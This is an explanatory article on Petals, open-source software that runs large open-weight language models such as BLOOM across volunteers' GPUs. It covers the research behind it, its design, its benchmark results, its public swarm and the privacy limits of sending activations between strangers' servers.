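# Petals: running large open language models on volunteers' computers

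## The problem Petals addressed and the research behind it

Petals is open-source software for running large language models on computers that belong to many people. Each participant with a graphics card loads a small part of a model and runs it for others over the internet. Together the participants form a swarm, which can run a model too large for any one of their machines, or adapt it to a new task. A swarm can be public, or private to a group of people who trust each other. Researchers from Yandex, HSE University, the University of Washington and Hugging Face released Petals in 2022. By then anyone could download some of the largest language models, but most researchers had no machine that could run them. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presented the software as a solution to this problem.

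### Tokens, blocks and GPU memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so every new token requires a full pass through the model.

The pass starts with the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of transformer layers, or blocks. Each block multiplies its input by large arrays of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, and produces a new list of the same length for the next block. The lists passed between blocks are called activations. Each block also uses results from earlier tokens, which it stores in an attention cache to avoid reprocessing those tokens each time.

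The researchers first tested Petals on BLOOM-176B. According to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the model has 176 billion parameters, 70 blocks and activations of 14,336 numbers per token. The embeddings take up about 3.6 billion of the parameters, which leaves roughly 2.5 billion for each block.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does these multiplications quickly, provided that the weights sit in its own memory. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, BLOOM needs

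176 billion × 2 bytes = 352 GB.

Borzunov and colleagues estimated that a gaming card such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3070 had the raw computing power for a full BLOOM step in under a second. But the card has only 8 GB of memory, and BLOOM needs 352 GB, which would fill 44 cards. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduces that to 22 cards at 8 bits per weight. A system that distributes whole blocks needs more cards than this. A BLOOM block takes almost 5 GB at 16 bits, so an 8 GB card has room for only one and the model needs 70 cards. At 8 bits, three blocks just about fit on a card, so the model needs 24 cards.

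### An open model that few could run

BLOOM came from BigScience, a research workshop that set out to build a very large language model in the open. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace the workshop to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and representatives of GENCI and IDRIS, the two bodies behind the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. They objected, among other things, that companies trained models of this size privately, without oversight from the wider research community. The workshop held its launch event in May 2021, and the whole project took a year and a half. More than 1,200 people registered and formed 30 working groups on topics ranging from training data to law. Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. BigScience then published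 BLOOM's weights, making it an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters.

Once trained, the model would have fit on five of those A100s, but even five were far more than most researchers could afford. Updating all its weights, the traditional way to adapt a model, would have taken almost 3 TB of GPU memory. So people looked for ways to avoid these hardware requirements.

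Offloading was one. The weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory (RAM) or on its disk, and the GPU loads them a layer or so at a time, computes, and moves on. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, worked out the best case for BLOOM. At 8 bits per weight the model occupies 176 GB. A fast connection between RAM and GPU (PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes) carries 256 gigabits per second, and a byte has 8 bits, so one pass over all the weights takes at least

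176 GB × 8 / 256 Gbit/s = 5.5 seconds.

Every token needs such a pass, so a reply of 100 tokens would take more than nine minutes, even with an infinitely fast GPU and no delays. Many computers also lack the 176 GB of RAM needed for this speed, and loading from a solid-state disk instead takes at least 22 seconds per token. Offloading suits bulk work, where the GPU can run many texts through a layer before it loads the next layer. Someone chatting with the model has only one text and waits for each token.

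The other workaround was a hosted interface (API), where a company runs the model on its own machines and customers send it text. This is easy to use and enough for many purposes, but it suited research less well. Someone who studies how a model works may need to read its activations or change the path that data takes through it, and most APIs of the time allowed neither. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) points out that providers can also retire a model, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on it.

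### Moving activations instead of weights

Offloading is slow because all the weights have to travel to the GPU for each token. Petals leaves the weights in place, spread over many GPUs, and moves the activations. For one token in BLOOM these amount to

14,336 numbers × 2 bytes = 28,672 bytes,

or about 28 KB. A connection of 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, carries that in about 2.3 milliseconds. Even if the activations cross 22 such connections on their way through the model, the transfers add up to only about 50 milliseconds, against 5.5 seconds for reloading the weights.

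This calculation depends on the attention cache. Without it, each step would require sending the activations for the whole text so far. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 28.7 MB, which takes 2.3 seconds per connection, and the advantage disappears after three machines.

Each handover also adds a delay on top of the transfer time, because even a small message takes time to reach another city or continent. If each of 22 handovers has a delay of 50 milliseconds, the delays alone add 1.1 seconds to every token. That is still faster than offloading, but it means that the number of machines and the distance between them can matter far more than the speed of their connections.

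Small models gain little from this approach. BLOOM has a smaller version with 7.1 billion parameters, and by the same formula, offloading it takes 0.22 seconds per token, which would be hard for a network of volunteers to match. The large model has 25 times as many weights, but its activations per token are only 3.5 times as large. Borzunov and colleagues found that above about 50 billion parameters, sending activations over a slow network can be faster than reloading layers from a computer's own memory.

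### Volunteer computing before Petals

By then, people had been lending out their idle computers for two decades. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, began in October 2000 as a screen saver that anyone could install. A single processor of the time could simulate about one nanosecond of motion per day, so a few microseconds would have taken decades. Larson, Snow and colleagues (2009), in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home*, counted more than 40,000 participants and 10,000 years of processor time within about twelve months. This was possible because the project divided long simulations into small "work units", which *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale*, a later paper by the project's scientists, describes as completely independent of one another. A volunteer's computer fetches a unit, works on it for as long as it takes, and sends back the result.

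Leela Zero applied the same pattern to a neural network. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released this Go program in October 2017, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, in which a network improves by learning from games against itself. This training takes an enormous number of games, which volunteers' computers played. A chess version, Leela Chess Zero, followed in 2018. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) observed in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* that its volunteers, too, only produce games, while the network trains on a single central server.

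In all these projects, a volunteer who switches off their computer barely affects the others, because only one game or work unit is lost and another machine can do it instead.

Text generation has to run in sequence, so it cannot be divided up the way Folding@home's work is. Block 2 needs the output of block 1, and so on up to block 70, and the model cannot start the next token until it has finished the previous one. With 22 servers, a 100-token reply takes 2,200 handovers, one after another. A slow server delays every token, and a server that disconnects stops generation unless the software can find a substitute, which Petals does. Folding@home's success was therefore good evidence that people would donate computing time, but much weaker evidence that a language model could run on it.

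### Learning@home, Hivemind and SWARM

Most of the research that led to Petals was about training models. Ryabinin and Gusev asked in 2020 whether volunteers could train a network too large for any one of their computers. They planned for a thousand to a million ordinary PCs on home connections, and expected 5–20% of them to fail at least once a day. A plain chain of machines looked hopeless under those conditions, because training stops when a single machine fails.

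Their system, Learning@home, got around this with a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer consists of many small sub-networks ("experts") and only a few of them process any given input. If a chosen expert does not respond, the system averages the outputs of the others. Participants find experts through a distributed hash table, a directory that their computers hold jointly without a central server, as in BitTorrent. The tests were small. In one, a language model with 256 experts learned despite simulated delays averaging one second and a simulated failure rate of 10%. Another used three rented GPUs in the United States and Europe.

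Petals uses the same kind of directory, where its servers list the blocks they hold. Unlike Learning@home, it cannot work with parts missing, because BLOOM needs all 70 blocks for every token. The Learning@home team also turned its methods into a software library, Hivemind, which Petals uses for communication between machines.

The next experiment used real volunteers. In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) recruited 40 people, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a Bengali language model, sahajBERT, with Hivemind. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 active at once, and the researchers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on a conventional setup of eight data-center GPUs. The model scored 92.0% at sorting news articles by topic, against 90.1% for XLM-R, a much larger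 multilingual model, but scored about a point lower than XLM-R at recognizing names.

The experiment succeeded on a small scale. sahajBERT has 17 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as BLOOM, and each device that trained it ran the whole model. The experiment therefore did not show whether volunteers could split a single large model among themselves. It did address some problems with home computers, such as routers and firewalls that block incoming connections. Diskin and colleagues got around these partly by relaying traffic through a third machine, and Petals uses relays for the same purpose.

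Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) returned to the chain in *SWARM Parallelism*, starting from an observation they named the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result sent to the next machine has only n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the computing by eight and the traffic by four, so sending data takes a smaller share of the time as models grow. Over connections of 500 megabits per second, they found that GPUs were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of those in BERT, a small model from 2018, and 82% of the time with layers the size of those in GPT-3. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between two continents, the GPT-3-sized layers still kept the GPUs busy 60% of the time.

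In SWARM, several machines hold the same stage of the chain, and each batch of data goes to whichever of them has capacity. Machines move from idle stages to overloaded ones, and training continues as long as every stage has at least one machine. The main test ran for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider can take back at any moment. This makes them unreliable, much like volunteers' computers, though they sit in data centers.

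The SWARM paper appeared in January 2023, some months after the first release of Petals, so the two projects overlapped. The revised Petals paper credits SWARM with two techniques. One is compressing activations to 8 bits before sending them, which cuts the data sent per BLOOM token from 28 KB to about 14 KB. The other is a method for splitting large batches between servers during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

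### The authors and the code

The Petals paper has eight authors, five of whom had ties to Yandex at the time. Alexander Borzunov and Max Ryabinin were affiliated with both Yandex and HSE University, Dmitry Baranchuk and Artem Chumachenko were affiliated only with Yandex, and Pavel Samygin was at the Yandex School of Data Analysis. Colin Raffel and Younes Belkada were at Hugging Face, and Belkada was also affiliated with ENS Paris-Saclay in France. Tim Dettmers was at the University of Washington.

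By the time of the 2023 follow-up paper, Chumachenko had moved to Neiro.ai. Petals was formally linked to BigScience, and the two projects also had people in common. Le Scao and colleagues credit Ryabinin, Dettmers, Belkada and Raffel among the contributors to BigScience's BLOOM model.

Two people wrote most of the software. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects, lists 513 commits, or recorded changes, to the Petals code. Borzunov made 243 of them and a contributor with the username "justheuristic" made 184, together 83% of the total. Baranchuk made 31, Chumachenko 22 and Ryabinin 16. These counts are a rough guide to who did what, because a commit can be one corrected typo or a month's work. They also leave out the earlier work on Hivemind.

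## How Petals works and how fast it ran in tests

### From the client through the chain and back

A Petals user runs a client, a program that holds the model's embeddings, while servers run the model's blocks. For BLOOM, a client needs at least 12 GB of RAM, mostly for the embeddings, but doesn't need a GPU for ordinary text generation. A server needs 16 GB of RAM, a GPU with at least 8 GB of memory and a 100 megabit-per-second connection.

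When a user enters a prompt, the client finds a chain of servers that together hold all 70 blocks and opens a session with each of them. It looks up the prompt's tokens in the embedding table and sends the resulting numbers to the first server. That server runs its blocks, fills its attention cache and returns the activations, which the client passes to the next server, and so on. When the output of block 70 comes back, the client uses the embeddings again to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one and sends it through the same chain. From then on, the client sends only one token's activations at a time, because the servers have cached what they need from earlier tokens.

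Each server's output makes an extra trip through the client before reaching the next server. In the 2023 paper, Borzunov and colleagues describe a faster variant in which each server sends its output to the next server and the client at the same time. The client needs a copy in case a server fails.

Every extra server adds a delay, so it helps if each one holds as many blocks as possible. Petals therefore quantizes BLOOM's weights to 8 bits, which cuts the number of cards needed from 44 to 22. The method keeps about 0.1% of the values, the outliers, at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8. Borzunov and colleagues checked the effect on three standard language tests. BLOOM's average score was 70.1 at 16 bits and 70.3 at 8 bits. The average for OPT-175B, a model of similar size, went from 75.3 to 74.9. These small differences, in opposite directions, suggest that rounding did little harm.

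On eight A100 GPUs, BLOOM ran about 5% slower with 8-bit weights than with 16-bit weights, generating 3.95 tokens per second instead of 4.18. The paper calls the slowdown negligible for larger batches, but it was about the same percentage for 32 texts at once (95.8 tokens per second instead of 100.6).

### Replacing a server that fails

When a server disconnects, its attention cache is lost. Petals can rebuild the cache because the client stores everything it has sent to each server. The client removes the failed server from its list, finds one or more servers with the missing blocks, and sends them the stored inputs in one go. The replacements run these inputs through their blocks to rebuild the cache, and generation continues where it stopped. The other servers in the chain keep their caches. This avoids both restarting the whole text and working without caches, which would require reprocessing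 all earlier tokens at every step.

Petals pays the cost of resending the whole text once per failure, whereas generation without caches pays it at every server for every token.

Borzunov and colleagues tested the method on the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, which they split across four GPUs. They made each handover between GPUs fail with a fixed probability and measured how many tokens per second each method generated in a text of 1,024 tokens:

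| Failures per handover | Restarting | No caches | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.01% | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1% | Not finished within an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Restarting after every failure is impractical for long texts because all the handovers must succeed in a single attempt. With four handovers per token, a text of 1,024 tokens takes 4,096 handovers. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^4,096, or about one in 10^18. Petals only has to repair the chain about once every 25 tokens.

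Restarting is faster when failures are rare, which the researchers attribute to their own code being less mature. Running without caches also works well for short texts. At 128 tokens and a 1% failure rate, it ran at 3.44 steps per second, compared with 3.38 for Petals. All four GPUs were in one machine, so the experiment tested how well the recovery method works but didn't measure how often volunteers' computers drop out.

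### Choosing servers and blocks

In a large swarm, many different chains can run the same model. The client estimates how long each would take per token by adding up, for every server in the chain,

network delay + number of blocks × computing time per block.

Servers measure and publish their own computing speed, and the client pings them to measure network delay. For example, a server that is 100 milliseconds away and runs 20 blocks at 10 milliseconds each takes 300 milliseconds per token. Two nearby servers, each with a delay of 10 milliseconds and running 10 blocks at 15 milliseconds each, take 320 milliseconds together, so the client would choose the distant server. Finding the best full chain from block 1 to block 70 is a shortest-path problem. The client solves it with D* Lite, an algorithm that can adjust the route when a server leaves instead of planning the whole route again.

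Servers choose which blocks to hold. Every token passes through every block, so the block with the least capacity limits the whole swarm. A new server first measures how many tokens per second its GPU and its connection can each handle, and takes the lower number as its capacity. It then reads from the shared directory how much capacity each block already has, and looks for the lowest-capacity stretch of neighboring blocks that fits in its memory.

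Take a model of six blocks with these capacities, in tokens per second:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A server with room for two blocks compares pairs of consecutive blocks by their lower capacity first, then by the higher one if there is a tie. Blocks 1 and 2 give (20, 50), blocks 2 and 3 give (20, 20), and blocks 3 and 4 give (20, 40). All other pairs have capacities of at least 40. The server takes blocks 2 and 3, the lowest pair. If it can handle 30 tokens per second, the capacity of both blocks rises to 50, and the swarm's limit rises from 20 to 40, the capacity of block 4.

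This rule considers one server at a time and does not guarantee the best arrangement overall. In small cases where the researchers could check every possible arrangement, it usually reached 90–100% of the best throughput.

Servers also leave, which can open gaps, so each server regularly checks whether it should move to different blocks. It simulates the move and the moves that other servers would then make, and switches only if the swarm's throughput would end up at least 20% higher. The threshold exists because a server that drops a block also drops its attention caches, which interrupts anyone using them.

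To test this, Borzunov and colleagues simulated a swarm on 206 virtual machines without GPUs. Each had a random capacity of up to 100 tokens per second and room for 1 to 10 of BLOOM's 70 blocks. The number of machines online rose and fell as it might over a day, from 100–110 at the peak to 15–25 at the low point, when they had room for only one or two copies of the model. With full rebalancing, the swarm stayed connected throughout and mostly kept within 10–15% of the best possible throughput. When servers chose their blocks well on joining but never moved, throughput fell quickly as others left. When they chose at random, the swarm usually had no complete chain.

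The simulation left out a problem that appears when many people use a swarm at once. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, He and colleagues ran BLOOM-176B on a modified Petals with 9 and then 26 servers, made by dividing up A100 GPUs, and simulated the network between them. Requests arrived on average every ten seconds or every two seconds. Their own rules for placing blocks and choosing chains cut the average time per token by 60–80%. In one setup, the average fell from 4.76 seconds to 1.43 seconds.

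Most of the difference came from memory. Each conversation needs its own attention cache on every server in its chain, but Petals reserves a fixed amount of memory for caches regardless of the number of users. It fills the rest with blocks, 53 on an 80 GB A100. When several requests arrive together, the cache space runs out and new requests wait. Sun and colleagues put only 41 blocks on the same card, which can make chains longer but leaves room for more conversations. Most of the time saved was therefore in the wait for the first token, and a lone user of an idle swarm should gain much less. Sun and colleagues also proved that finding the best combination of block placement and routing is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly, so any practical system has to approximate.

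### Speed on full-size models

Borzunov and colleagues measured how many tokens per second a client could generate with Petals and compared this with offloading on a single GPU. Their tests included a fast network, with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip delay under 5 milliseconds, and a slow one, with a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds.

| Model and servers | Fast network | Slow network | Offloading, measured |
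|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), three T4s | 2.29 | 1.57 | 0.139 |
| BLOOM, three A100s | 1.71 | 1.23 | 0.0495 |
| BLOOM, ten RTX 3090s, ten users at once | 1.17 | 0.34 | 0.0427 |

The last row is perhaps the most relevant to a group of researchers with one GPU each. Even when all ten generated text at the same time over the slow network, each got about eight times the speed of offloading alone.

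The researchers also ran BLOOM on 14 real servers owned by individuals and university labs in Europe and North America. The servers had a mix of gaming and workstation graphics cards and connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second, and four were behind firewalls. This swarm generated 0.83 tokens per second, so a 100-token reply took two minutes. Offloading could reach 0.18 tokens per second at best.

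The 2023 paper sums up Petals' advantage over offloading as "up to 10×", but the number depends heavily on the baseline. The real-world swarm was 4.6 times as fast as the theoretical limit for offloading BLOOM, 0.18 tokens per second, and the three A100s were 9.5 times as fast. The same A100s were 35 times as fast as offloading measured with the DeepSpeed library. DeepSpeed reached only about a quarter of the theoretical limit, so better offloading software could have closed much of the gap. For Llama 2, the paper gives only the measured comparison, in which Petals was 16 times as fast. Llama 2 takes up about 35 GB at the 4 bits per weight used in the test. Over the fast connection assumed for BLOOM's limit, offloading could in theory reach 0.9 tokens per second, which would reduce Petals' lead to 2.5 times.

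Without Petals, BLOOM ran at 2.46 tokens per second on one machine with three A100s joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. Splitting the model across separate servers reduced that speed by 30%, even on the fast network.

Bandwidth had little effect on how fast Petals generated text. When the researchers cut it from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second and kept the network delay the same, Llama 2 stayed at 2.29 tokens per second and BLOOM on three A100s slowed from 1.71 to 1.66. Even at the lower bandwidth, one token's compressed activations take about a millisecond to send. Raising the delay to 100 milliseconds added 0.2 seconds per token with three servers. With twelve smaller virtual servers, it added almost a second per token, and speed fell from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second.

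Petals can lose its speed advantage over offloading when it processes large batches. The researchers ran 64 sequences of 128 tokens through BLOOM together, 8,192 tokens in all. With a batch this large, offloading loads each block once for thousands of tokens, while Petals must send the activations for all of them at every handover, which takes over nine seconds at 100 megabits per second. On the slow network, three A100s running Petals processed 112 tokens per second, while one A100 with offloading processed 152. The ten users with RTX 3090s each got 17 tokens per second with Petals and 109 with offloading. Petals did better on the fast network, where three A100s processed 254 tokens per second, but Borzunov and colleagues calculated in the 2022 paper that three A100s could reach up to 325 with offloading on all of them. Someone who has many documents to process and doesn't need any single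 one quickly may therefore do better without a swarm.

### Fine-tuning over a swarm

Petals can also adapt a model to a task through parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The trained parameters stay on the client's computer. The servers' weights never change, so several people can train for different tasks on the same servers without affecting each other.

In prompt tuning, for example, the client trains a few artificial tokens that go in front of every input. To teach BLOOM to sort texts into two categories, the client also trains a small classifier for the model's output. It sends a batch of texts through the chain, classifies the results and computes the error. It then goes through the chain in reverse, and each server calculates gradients, which measure how changes to its input would affect the error. The client uses them to adjust its artificial tokens and the classifier, then moves on to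 the next batch. If a server fails, the client repeats the pass, because training needs no attention caches between requests.

Borzunov and colleagues measured the speed of this with BLOOM on three A100s and the fast network. They also tried prefix tuning, which adds trained values at every block and so has several times more parameters to train. The ranges cover batches of 8 and 32 texts and prompts of 4 and 16 artificial tokens:

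| Method | Forward pass (tokens/s) | Backward pass (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 196–293 | 57–85 |
| Prefix tuning | 111–256 | 42–85 |

At the best prompt-tuning speeds, one training step on 32 texts of 128 tokens each takes about 14 seconds for the forward pass and 48 for the backward pass. A thousand such steps would take around 17 hours, which is slow but feasible for a lab that could not otherwise train the model.

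Training the model to predict text takes more computation on the client, which must compare each output with all 250,880 tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary. A client with a GPU ran at nearly the same speed as before, but one without a GPU was 5 to 10 times slower.

### How newer systems change the comparison

Petals' advantage over offloading depended on models using all their weights for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, the design Learning@home used in 2020, and use only a small share of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 20 billion of its expert parameters for each token.

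*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on this. While it generates text, the experts stay in ordinary RAM and run on the computer's main processors, so their weights don't have to be copied to the GPU, which handles the rest of the model. On one machine, DeepSeek-R1 generated 21.5 tokens per second at its original precision, and Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, generated 22.4. That is about 26 times the speed of BLOOM on the 14 volunteer servers, though the models are different and the hardware is much newer. A 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 28 tokens per second, compared with 22 for KTransformers, an earlier program of the same kind.

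The machine had two server processors, 1.15 TB of RAM and two RTX 5090 graphics cards, far more than a home computer has. Even the 4-bit model needs 404 GB of RAM. But a research lab might well own such a machine, and Petals was intended for research labs.

People with ordinary hardware can now use programs that combine the devices in one home. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four consumer devices over Wi-Fi at 674 milliseconds per token, or about 1.5 tokens per second, which is similar to Petals' speeds with Llama 2 on three data-center cards. It also ran a 32-billion-parameter model at 26 tokens per second using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together.

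Researchers have kept working on running models over the internet, but much of this work now aims to process many texts at once. Delay is still an obstacle. According to *DeServe* (2025), vLLM, a standard program for serving models, had 58% lower throughput when a model was split between machines across the United States than when it was kept in one place.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured Petals on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. When a 30-billion-parameter model processed 32 texts at once, communication took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% inside a data center. Their extension of Petals, BloomBee, compresses activations without loss and splits batches so that GPUs can compute while data is in transit. It reached 1.76 times Petals'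 throughput at 20 megabits per second, but on faster connections it sometimes only matched Petals. Part of the gain may also come from how Petals was set up. Petals sent 416 KB per handover in these tests, which corresponds to 16 bits per number, so it apparently ran without the 8-bit compression of activations that its developers describe. That compression would have halved the traffic, while BloomBee's cut it by a quarter.

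In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) criticize Petals for letting each server choose its blocks without an overall plan. Their system plans where to place blocks across all GPUs together and favors short chains within one region. It had up to 3.6 times the throughput of HexGen, another distributed system, on seven consumer GPUs in data centers about 10 milliseconds apart. They did not test it against Petals. Delays between volunteers' homes on different continents would also be much longer than those in the test.

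## The public network: use, privacy and reliability

The developers released the software and opened a public swarm that anyone could use and anyone with a suitable GPU could join. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried it on January 2, 2023, from Google Colab, a browser-based service for running code. His client downloaded 8 GB of BLOOM's 352 GB, and he reported that it worked as advertised.

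### The chatbot, the monitor and early outages

People who didn't want to write code could use a chatbot on the project's website. The site's web server ran the Petals client and passed each message to the swarm, and programmers could connect their own applications to the server. The chatbot first used BLOOM, which continues a text but wasn't trained specifically to answer questions. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms include a warning not to expect anything like ChatGPT. Because BLOOM often went off-topic, the developers switched in early 2023 to BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

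The swarm monitor, a status page, shows which blocks each server holds, how fast it is and whether it is online. According to the monitor's documentation, servers also use it to check that others can reach them before announcing themselves. New participants find the swarm through a fixed list of addresses. Petals has no central server, but the public swarm still relied on a few particular machines, and one early fix was titled "add initial peer that did not crash".

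The public swarm also had problems that had not appeared in the controlled tests. In simulations, letting servers move to other blocks had kept the swarm connected. On the public swarm, servers moved too often, which caused downtime until the developers reduced these moves in version 1.1.1. The developers also stopped servers from moving when this would break the chain.

According to Petals' *Releases*, clients before version 2.0 didn't properly choose nearby, fast servers and could end up with a slow chain of servers. Before version 2.1, a server could freeze for a few seconds while it processed another user's long prompt.

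### Supported models and served models

Petals supports a model if its code can split and run that type of model. To use the model through the public swarm, though, people need volunteers who are serving every one of its blocks at that moment. The evidence for this is good for the models of 2023 and missing for those of 2024:

| Model | Date | Evidence that volunteers served it |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (176B) | By January 2023 | Willison ran it |
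| BLOOMZ (176B) | Early 2023 | The developers added it to the swarm and the chatbot |
| LLaMA-65B, also with Guanaco | Mid-2023 | The developers reported LLaMA-65B in the swarm and offered Guanaco in the chatbot |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Mid-2023 | The developers reported it in the swarm |
| Stable Beluga 2 (70B) | August 2023 | The developers called it the most popular model |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | The chatbot ran it |
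| Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 (405B) | By September 2024 | None beyond the project's list of supported models |

Guanaco is an adapter, a small set of added parameters that turns LLaMA into a chatbot. Servers load it alongside the model, and each client chooses whether to use it. Stable Beluga 2 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. In August 2023, the Petals developers repackaged it so that clients had to download 1.05 GB instead of about 20 GB (Petals, 2023).

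The copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms uses Llama 3.1 as its main example but refers readers to the monitor to see which models are available. At 4 bits per weight, the model's 405 billion parameters take up about 203 GB, so a single copy would fill nine 24 GB graphics cards, with hardly any room for attention caches.

Some users may not have had the code for it either. In November 2026 the newest packaged version of Petals was still 2.2.0.post1. Its description lists Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, but not Mixtral or Llama 3.1.

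Falcon 180B came with its own license, and the developers weren't sure whether it allowed them to let people run the model from their own programs. They offered it only in the chatbot while they waited for an answer from TII, the model's maker.

The project advertises speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70B) and up to 4 for Falcon 180B. At those speeds, a 100-token reply takes about 17 seconds with Llama 2 and 25 with Falcon. The project doesn't give typical speeds or the number of servers involved. When Falcon 180B came out, the developers reported about 2 tokens per second in the chatbot, half the advertised maximum. The Llama 2 figure is more than twice the best speed in the controlled tests, which is plausible because the tests used slow T4 cards.

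### How many people used it

The project had 9,570 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2025 and 9,788 in late 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. That is a lot for research software, but starring a project only bookmarks it, and people can do so without installing Petals or sharing a GPU. In the year before the late-2025 count, users gave the project more than 600 new stars, but nobody made any commits to its code.

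Downloads are a closer measure of actual use. The Petals package was downloaded about 500 times a month in late 2025. Some of these downloads may have come from automated systems rather than people using the software. But the count leaves out anyone who installed Petals directly from GitHub, which is the method the project's instructions give for most people.

Ecosyste.ms attributes Petals' 513 commits to 21 people, but three of them appear under more than one email address, so there were really 17. The developers last changed the code on September 7, 2024. In the year before the late-2025 count, users opened ten issues and proposed six changes, none of which the developers adopted. The chatbot depended even more on one person, Borzunov. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a list of related projects, credits him with 106 of the 115 commits to its code. As of March 2026, nobody had changed the chatbot's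 code since April 2024.

There appears to be no dated public count of active servers. The monitor shows the current state of the swarm, and the example in its documentation lists eight servers but gives no date. It is also unclear whether volunteers were still serving any complete model in 2026. The end of development doesn't prove that the swarm was empty, because software can keep running without updates. Chen and colleagues tested Petals for their 2026 paper on three GPUs of their own, so their results don't show whether the public swarm was still serving a model.

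### Why volunteers would host

Yandex Research acknowledged in July 2023 that a volunteer platform only works if it has enough GPUs to handle its users' requests, but people can use Petals without contributing one. The project compares itself to BitTorrent, where people who download a file can easily share its pieces with others who want them. Using Petals doesn't leave people with anything other users need, so to contribute they must have a suitable GPU and keep it running for strangers.

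A few extra users slow each other down only a little. In a test with 12 virtual servers on a slow network, Borzunov and colleagues found that eight clients generating text at the same time each ran about 20% slower than a client on its own. With many more users, clients would face the waits for cache memory that Sun and colleagues measured.

When Petals had its first stable release, people who hosted part of the model got somewhat faster replies, and some may have wanted to give back to the community. The developers knew these incentives might not be enough, so they were working on "bloom points", which volunteers would earn by hosting and could spend on faster service, better security or perhaps other rewards.

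The developers apparently never finished the points system. The 2023 paper still described it as a proposal, and none of the project's 11 releases announced it. Instead, from version 2.0 on, volunteers who hosted at least ten blocks could have their name or a link shown on the monitor. This may appeal to a company that wants publicity, but it doesn't give volunteers priority when the swarm is busy.

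### Who can read the text

The first server in the chain can read what users write, even though no server needs to hold the whole model. It receives each token's entry from the embedding table, which is part of the open-weight model, so the server's owner can download the table and look up the token. BLOOM's vocabulary is small enough for a computer to check every entry quickly. The first server can also read the model's reply, because each new token passes through it.

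The developers intended the public swarm for research and asked people not to use it for sensitive data. Hackaday's *bittorrent for language models* (2023) noted that some of a user's data goes out to the public, but suggested this might not matter much for experiments with a chatbot. Chatbot users also had to trust whoever ran the chatbot's web server, which received their messages as ordinary text.

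Servers further down the chain can't simply look up the tokens, because earlier blocks have already transformed the numbers. Recent research suggests that this gives little protection. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, studied systems that, like Petals, split a model between participants. They recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews from LLaMA-65B's activations, even after the largest number of blocks they tested. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts almost always produce different activations in standard transformer models, and gave a method for recovering the exact text. Petals compresses activations before sending them, which may make exact recovery harder.

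Trusting only the first server is therefore not enough. Since version 1.1.3, clients have been able to use only servers they choose, but those servers must together hold all of the model's blocks. The other option is a private swarm. Borzunov and colleagues give the example of several labs or small companies that share access to a confidential dataset and pool their GPUs to process it. This solves their privacy problem, but they can no longer use the public's GPUs.

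Borzunov and colleagues also suggested two technical ways to protect data in the future. The first is secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on data that none of them can read. This requires a lot of extra communication, and delays between servers are already Petals' main weakness. The second is hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Nvidia offers this on data-center GPUs, but the gaming cards that many volunteers own have generally lacked it.

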